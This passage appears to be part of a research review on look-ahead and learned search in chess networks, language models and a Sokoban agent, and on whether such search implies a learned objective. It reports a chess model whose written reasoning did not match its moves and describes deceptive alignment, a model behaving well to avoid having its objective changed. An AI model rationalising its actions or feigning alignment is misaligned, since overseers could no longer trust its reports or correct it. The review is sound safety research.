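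Larger runs used 60 million tokens and mixed in some of every other kind of data. The run built on best moves reached an average rank of 0.82, and the one built on best lines reached 0.75. gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, scored 0.66. The best-move model's written reasoning did not always match its moves. In one answer, it discussed moving the king and activating the rooks, then played a move from b2 to b3 that it had never mentioned. Reinforcement learning improved this model's moves but made such mismatches common. The best-line model's reasoning mostly continued to match its moves.

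The best-move model seems to have chosen its moves in the forward pass and then written reasoning to rationalise them, as the researchers also suggest. The match between reasoning and move in the best-line model is a better sign, but another language model judged that match by reading the text. As with the maze traces, a match also doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the move.

The study also counted reasoning habits like those in the Countdown work and found no clear trend among the stronger models. Three things predicted a good result after reinforcement learning: how well the fine-tuned model already played, how often the moves in its reasoning were legal, and how highly a judge rated the reasoning. Search habits may therefore help only once a model can represent the problem accurately, which is easy in Countdown but not in chess.

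A final test used 600 checkmate problems on the unusual boards that Mészáros and colleagues had designed. The best chess-trained model, which had learned from best moves and then best lines, found mate in 14.8 percent of them. The larger gpt-oss-120b found it in 78.3 percent, although it ranked lower on average in ordinary positions. The chess-trained model had learned to play better moves on familiar boards without gaining a general ability to find mate. The general model's greater size may explain part of its success, but its training had evidently given it a method that still worked on unfamiliar boards.

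## Look-ahead measured in web-trained language models

A model can learn from web text to write out attempts and corrections without learning to look ahead inside a forward pass. To test for internal look-ahead, researchers have used much the same methods that showed that Leela depends on later moves. Ordinary text has no board, so they usually check whether a later word influences the one the model is writing now.

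### Preparing for later words

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two reasons why the activations at one position might help a model predict later words. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because a later position will need it, even if it doesn't help the current prediction. Breadcrumbs are features computed for the current prediction that also happen to help later ones.

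Ordinary training can produce both. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j and θᵢ the weights as used at position i. The training signal adds up

Σᵢ Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The gradient terms with j = i improve the prediction at each position. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to reduce the error at a later position j, and only these terms train the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues remove them in what they call myopic training. Later positions can still use earlier activations, but training no longer adjusts those activations to reduce later errors. The resulting increase in loss, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

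They first built an artificial task that requires pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is on, the model must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers; otherwise it repeats the current number. A small network does far better if it computes each sine when the number arrives, before it knows whether it will need the result. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this. With p at 0.3, their normalized loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. With p at 0.01, any given sine has a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, but the ordinary models still computed it.

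The gap was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short passages.

| Training method | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94 percent of the benefit of context, since (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28) = 0.94. At this size, breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit. The gap widened with size in a second family of models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so myopic training may have caused part of their gap by disrupting what they had already learned.

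The myopia gap doesn't measure look-ahead, because a model can pre-cache or look ahead without doing the other. A model that stores a sine for later use is pre-caching, but the sine doesn't represent any future output. If a model anticipates "accountant" to choose "an" over "a", it is looking ahead, but the anticipated word improves the present prediction, so myopic training would still reward it.

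In an earlier study, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about later words a single position can hold. They took one activation vector from GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, and transplanted it into a run on an unrelated prompt. For example, the vector at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" might make the second run continue with "New York City". With a prompt tuned to bring out this information, the method predicted later tokens with more than 48 percent accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies.

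The test cases came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The finding is also only correlational evidence of look-ahead. A representation of the city would help the model predict both "New" and "York", so a researcher could read "York" from it even if "York" played no part in the choice of "New".

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

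In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found causal evidence of look-ahead in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The team approximated the model's layers with sparse features, as Lin and colleagues later did for Leela, and traced which features led to "rabbit". The important features were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the team had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the last word. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

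When they then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because "like a" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". The "rabbit" features had also supported the word "like" by activating other features that normally precede a comparison. The same change at any other position had no effect on the ending.

The team also injected words that the model had not planned. In another couplet, the first line ended in "light", and the model had continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". After the team injected "green", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light" but leads naturally to the new word. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

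These experiments provide more direct evidence than most of the work on Leela, because the researchers inserted a specific later word and the model wrote a line that led to it. They show that a representation of a later word can influence the word the model is writing now. The two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", also show that the model can represent more than one possible ending. But the experiments did not show that the model worked out a line for each ending and chose the better one. The sound of the first line could activate both words, and the model could use the more strongly activated one without comparing the lines they would produce.

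The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

### From one word ahead to a whole line

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Only backward planning is look-ahead in the sense relevant here, because only then does the future word affect an earlier choice.

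Their simplest test requires looking ahead one word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an" where it belonged. Models can make this kind of error even when they can work out the coming word. In a similar test, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

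In the models, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, while strengthening them helped models with four and eight billion parameters produce it. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and doesn't need such features to promote it.

Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that models plan ahead when writing rhyming couplets. They suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while without steering they rhymed about 60 percent of the time. To test whether the rest of the line had prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had the models supply it again while still steering them towards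 that rhyme. The models were no more likely to produce it from the line written under steering than from the original line. These models seem to write most of a line without preparing for its ending, then look back for the rhyming sound when the line is nearly over.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each rhyme in a pair, they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines with that rhyme, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations at one token. When the first line of one couplet ended in "brick", Gemma 2 9B completed the second with "enduring every trick". When steered towards "rain", it completed the line with "enduring sun and rain" instead.

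The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word and had each model complete the remaining text. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines produced the original one. So the words before the rhyme do lead up to it to some extent.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if this preparation is short. In the "brick" example, only the last three words of the line change. Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, which usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that anticipate a specific word within a short phrase, such as "night" in "in the night". Both results would fit models that look a few words ahead without planning the whole line.

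In most of Maar and colleagues' models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, where the rhyming sound enters the network. Making "brick" resemble "pain" there is much like giving the model a different first line. A model that retrieved this sound again at every word would respond to the change without having formed any plan at the line break.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined activations at the line break in three families of open models. Probes could detect the coming rhyme there, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then replaced these activations with those from a second couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the second couplet's rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although probes had detected the rhyme in those models too.

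Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. The result also doesn't establish that Gemma prepares its line in advance, because Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme. The 63 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts, with rates for individual pairs ranging from 40 to 90 percent.

In their control, which used ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Eight tokens is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme in a couplet. Models therefore seem to store this kind of information when the form of the text requires it, rather than routinely.

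### Planning and improvising in code

Rhymes are an unusual case because their position and sound are partly fixed in advance. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) also looked for planning in short programming tasks. They counted a feature as a plan if it favoured a future token and if suppressing it changed the next token and the words in between, and removed the future token from the output. They called it improvisation if the feature mattered only immediately before its token.

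In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to write Python code to sort a list by the second element of each entry. Python numbers elements from zero, so the code needed the digit 1 near its end. A feature favouring "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the sorting rule and failed the test.

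Of 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, the method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, while the other 36 had no clear classification. The researchers found no rule for which tasks would involve planning, and the model sometimes switched between planning and improvisation from one token to the next. Given the couplet about the carrot, the model improvised a valid rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

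They also ran the base model, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it represented two future tokens that belonged to different formulas, and suppressing the wrong one produced the correct program. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it. The model held two competing plans in that failure, but nothing there shows that it compared where they would lead, as a search would.

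### Problems solved without writing

Studies of features cover only small or medium-sized models, or a few examples from larger ones. The difficulty of the problems a model can solve when it must answer immediately is a broader but less direct measure, and it sets an upper limit on any internal look-ahead.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, published in December 2025, measured this with easy mathematics problems. The time horizon is the length of problem, in minutes of human work, that a model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months. At that rate, the best models a year later would reach

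3.5 × 2^(12/9) ≈ 8.8 minutes,

though this is an extrapolation and not a measurement. The human times are also uncertain, because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

The time a person needs to solve a problem does not show how many steps of look-ahead a model needs. A person may spend three minutes on a long sum that a network can do largely in parallel, or on a problem whose pattern the network has learned to recognise. Questions that chain facts together give a better count of dependent steps. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, the model must first find that age. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt reports the following accuracy without written reasoning.

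| Model | Two linked facts (%) | Three linked facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |

Opus 4 did better on these questions than the newer Opus 4.5, so this ability does not rise steadily with each release.

A model could answer a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, from memory if its training text happened to contain the combination. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a way to rule this out by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was already familiar. This shows that some internal reasoning takes place, and suggests that how a model learned a fact affects whether it can use that fact as an intermediate step.

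Linking facts requires serial computation, but it need not involve any future state or choice between alternatives. High scores therefore show that a network has the capacity for some internal look-ahead, but not that it uses that capacity to look ahead.

### How to test whether search-like text is the cause

None of these studies separates the effect of search-like text from that of everything else in training. The models within each family vary in size, and their training mixtures all include poems, grammar, program code and debugging threads. Gemma, Qwen and Llama also differ in architecture and tokenization, so even a clear difference between two of them could have many causes.

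Ordinary text could also teach look-ahead, even when it records no search. A model that anticipates the coming noun is better at predicting "a" or "an", which is useful in almost every document. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time, where planning is common and useful enough in training. They add that pretraining may reward planning only weakly, because the model receives the correct earlier words whatever it predicted, so it never has to continue from a badly prepared sentence. Reinforcement learning may reward planning more, because the model continues from its own earlier output.

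Experiments on artificial data show that the kind of text can change how far ahead a model represents its output. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), activations held information mainly about the next few tokens when the text came from a formal grammar, but about much more distant tokens when the task was to find a path. The longer range on path-finding also appeared in models trained only to predict the next token. However, path-finding text differs from formal-grammar text in many ways, and the result does not show whether the model uses the information in its activations.

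In a data-ablation experiment, researchers would train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in their search-like text. They would first have to find that text, including debugging threads, annotated games and solutions that include failed attempts. They could then compare models trained on four versions of the corpus.

| Version | Treatment of the search-like documents |
|---|---|
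| Full | Left unchanged |
| Removed | Replaced by other text on the same subjects and of similar difficulty |
| Solutions only | Failed attempts cut out, with other text added to restore the length |
| Swapped | Failed attempts exchanged between documents |

The third version would separate the effect of the failed attempts from the effect of the knowledge around them. The fourth would test whether the failed attempts' content matters or only their style, as the swapped traces did for mazes. Each version would need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the data.

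The researchers would apply the same tests to every model. They could change a planned word and measure the effect on the words before it, check how models choose between "a" and "an", and give them problems to solve with and without writing out steps. If removing failed attempts from the training text weakened written search but left internal look-ahead intact, the text would have taught models mainly what to write. If look-ahead also weakened while general language ability stayed the same, search-like text would be a probable cause. To distinguish look-ahead from search, the researchers would also need a test that changes how the model represents the outcome of one candidate continuation, as they would for Leela.

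Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need a large model. In the Qwen-3 family, even one-word look-ahead became reliable only at 14 billion parameters, so a negative result in small models would be weak evidence. Further training an existing model would cost less, but that model would already have been trained on the text whose effect the experiment is meant to measure.

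## Whether a model that searches has an objective of its own

Even clear proof that a network searches would not show what it is searching for. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a learned optimizer must also explicitly represent an objective, which may differ from the one used in training. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Its objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would produce the same behaviour in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would still navigate skilfully, but to those objects instead of the doors.

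### Conditions that favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training can do this work in advance by tuning rules of thumb, or the model can do it by searching when it runs. In their toy model, training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Producing a model that can do x bits of its own search costs f(x), and the remaining bits go into tuning, divided among the N situations. The best amount of search is

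x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x)) / N + x].

To illustrate, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Kinds of situation, N | Search by the model (bits) | Tuning per situation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

When situations vary, tuning has to be spread across all of them, whereas a model that searches can direct its whole search at the situation it faces. But chess doesn't fit the formula's assumptions well. Positions rarely repeat, yet the same weaknesses around a king recur in millions of them, so one well-tuned rule can serve many positions. Training on engine labels and expert transcripts may therefore favor tuning more than the formula suggests. Training on random Othello games gives a model no reason to search for good moves, because the moves in those games were chosen without regard to quality.

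Search traces reduce f(x), the amount of training needed to produce a model that does x bits of search, because they show the model a procedure it would otherwise have to discover during training. If they reduce f(x) to x²/4, the best amount of search for 100 kinds of situation rises from 50 bits to 200, which uses all the available training. Writing out the search also lets the model search for longer.

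Hubinger and colleagues also expect that pressure towards simple solutions will favour search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a list of turns through one long maze. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, notes, however, that transformer layers do not share weights, so a network that evaluates positions at several stages of a single pass must learn the evaluation separately for each stage. A model that writes out its search applies the same weights at every token and can learn the routine once. Pressure towards simplicity should therefore favour written search more than internal search.

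The third condition is the need to predict agents that optimize, since whatever a model uses to predict a planner could also be used to plan. Transcripts of human games are the most obvious case, but learning to predict them seems to reward search only a little, because explicit search barely improved the chess model Allie's predictions of human moves. Engine labels give a stronger reason to model search, because a search produced every label, though the network is trained only on the result. A model trained on search traces has to predict the search itself, step by step.

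Training must also be able to find the search algorithm. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so part of the algorithm usually has to be useful before the rest exists. This may be why Saparov and colleagues' networks often failed on larger graphs even when they had enough layers. Search traces make the algorithm easier to learn, because each correctly predicted step lowers the loss.

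### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

These conditions most favour search in models trained on traces, but such models have little need for an objective of their own because the prompt supplies the goal. In the A* tasks the goal is a coordinate, and in Countdown it is a number. The Stream of Search model did almost as well with targets it had never seen in training, so it must use the target as an input. It may represent the target explicitly and search for operations that reach it, which could satisfy the definition of a learned optimizer even though whoever writes the prompt chooses the target.

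Such a model could still learn the wrong goal. If every training maze had its exit in the same corner, a model that always headed for that corner would score perfectly. The written search might not reveal this. The maze models trained on swapped traces wrote searches that belonged to other mazes and presumably ended at other goals, but their final paths led to the goal in the prompt.

Engine labels and tree-search targets, by contrast, build one standard into every training example. A chess network receives a board and no instruction about what to achieve, so any objective has to be in its weights, though not necessarily in a compact form. In personal reflections on Jenner and colleagues' study, Jenner notes that Leela could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere. It might, for example, follow forcing lines and choose those that expose the enemy king or win a piece, using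 many separate rules that together tend to win games.

When a chess network behaves strangely, the cause may be its training objective or what it learned from that objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a mismatch between the designers' intention and the training objective an outer alignment problem, and a mismatch between the training objective and the model's own objective an inner alignment problem. Ruoss and colleagues' networks have an outer problem: they shuffle aimlessly in won positions partly because their labels score every forced mate at 100 percent. Leela's preference for safe moves in the forgotten puzzles is closer to an inner problem, since the search it imitated favoured the winning moves. However, Leela would make the same errors without an objective of its own if it had learned rules that work in most positions but fail in these.

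Transcript models are trained to predict players' moves, not to win. Maia-3 should blunder when the requested rating is 700, because players at that level do. Any objective it represents may be part of how it models the players and may change with their ratings.

Fine-tuning can favor short traces even when the imitated algorithm, such as A*, does not. The Searchformer procedure selected short successful traces, and one of the Stream of Search methods rewarded them directly. Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on running time to make models search less and rely more on rules worked out during training, so shorter traces may reflect less search rather than more efficient search. Rewarding only success can also weaken the connection between the trace and the answer, as it seems to have done for one of the maze models. None of these results shows that a model represents brevity or reward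 as something to pursue.

### A planner with different values from its reward

The most direct evidence of a learned objective comes from a network trained without search records to imitate. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the recurrent Sokoban network builds its plans. Parts of its memory, called path channels, each hold a map of the board for one direction of movement. High activity on a square means a box there will move in that direction.

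The network builds paths from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had observed. An obstacle adds negative activity that travels back along a path and erases it. Where two paths conflict, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger path remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections that carry this suppression, both routes stayed active.

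This differs from the group's 2024 study, which found no simultaneous plans. The channels also affect behaviour. Preventing the 59 path channels from carrying information between steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels. Blocking only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3 percent.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer and that the activity in its path channels works much like a value function. These values differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points for each step, because the path channels do not encode a route's length. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow only a few squares at a time and a short one tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

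The network therefore chooses between plans, but its criterion matches its reward only in ordinary conditions. The mismatch is harmless here. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective, because its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process, not from a quantity that it compares. The result shows that gradient descent can produce such a planner, but in an architecture that reuses its weights and keeps a memory between moves, so it may not apply to transformers trained on records.

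### Steering without search

A system may also pursue a goal without comparing plans. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Selection generates candidates, evaluates each one and keeps the best, and only the final choice has consequences. Control has a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path and corrects it as information arrives, without trying alternatives. A controller's goal may not be represented in any one place, because it can depend on the way many sensors and responses work together. A conventional chess program does both, since it searches to select each move and every move it plays has consequences.

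A network trained on engine labels could be a controller with no selection inside, steering most games towards a win by adjusting after each reply, without ever comparing two futures. Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a controller and a searcher are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same. Demski also questions whether the boundary between them is clear, and describes a range from brute-force search through heuristic search and direct calculation to decision trees and lookup tables. Written-out A* belongs near the search end. The transformers that learned coordinates for a grid calculate their answers directly, and Othello-GPT's local rules resemble decision trees.

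Richard Ngo objected that Demski's category includes every highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding systems that are completely short-sighted, such as a question-answering system that considers only its current answer, but did not settle on a definition of short-sightedness.

Demski also argues for focusing on represented objectives instead of search. There is little reason to expect a system that has learned one harmful habit to learn others that serve the same end, unless it has organized its behaviour around a goal. This is a strong argument that systematic misalignment depends more on a represented goal than on the method of pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would provide enough structure for a coherent objective, but conceded that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

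### Looking for the target

*Searching for Search* suggests asking where a model's optimization comes from. Choosing one of 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits of optimization, so choosing one of Countdown's 1,152 sequences takes about 10.2. If learned knowledge of patterns narrows the 24 possible first steps to three, it supplies log₂(24/3) = 3 of those bits. On this view, a model can rely partly on search and partly on learned knowledge, and researchers can try to measure the proportion.

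The essay also warns that a learned search might not search over complete solutions. A chess network could instead search over threats that any good plan must answer, or over familiar groups of pieces. Experiments that look for particular future moves, as most of the Leela work does, could miss this kind of search.

A more useful sign of general-purpose search would be a target stored separately from the search process that uses it. Researchers could then change the target and see whether the same process worked towards the new one. In a Countdown model, they could edit the representation of the target number partway through a search, without changing the prompt, and check whether the later operations work towards the new number. In Leela, they could look for an edit that makes the network play skilfully to lose. Bad play alone would not be enough, because damage to almost any part of the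 network can cause it.

A 2024 reply, *Searching for Searching for Search*, questions whether the programme is worth pursuing, because the concept of search is unclear. The target-editing test partly avoids this problem because it can succeed without agreement on which algorithms count as search.

### Views on what look-ahead means for safety

People who see learned search as central to the risk worry that a model will competently pursue the wrong goal. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the argument for current models, noting that next-word prediction could also produce a learned optimizer, whose objective need only agree with the training objective on the training data. A model that understood its training might even behave well to avoid having its objective changed, which is called deceptive alignment. Finding an editable target inside a network would support this view, particularly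 if the network pursued the new target competently on unfamiliar problems. Finding a target that differed from the intended one before anyone edited it would be stronger support.

In *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer, because more computation mainly makes them better models of their data. If he is right, unfamiliar problems should lead them to make errors and play worse, as networks trained on engine labels did in Chess960, rather than skilfully pursue some other goal. On Demski's view, a model can skilfully pursue the wrong goal without search. Evidence for this would be a model that consistently steered towards one unintended outcome in many new situations, even though tests capable of detecting whether it compared possible futures found no sign that it did.

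Jenner considers the Leela result only mildly useful for safety. Safety concerns about search usually apply to general-purpose search with a compact objective that could be swapped for another, and Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to contain that kind of search. Any search in Leela would probably depend on chess-specific knowledge. The attention heads that follow the movements of particular pieces are consistent with this judgement. It would be less plausible if an edit could make Leela play well towards a different goal.

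Jenner also told Filan that planning in language models might look quite different, and that similar work on them would be harder but closer to what matters for safety. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a step in that direction by studying a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes recovered a rough map from its activations, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions broadly fitted that map. After the model reasoned, its activations held less information about the grid's layout and more about the next action. But the task supplied the goal, and reading the goal's location from the activations does not show that this representation directs the model's choices. Changing the represented location and watching where the agent goes would test that directly.
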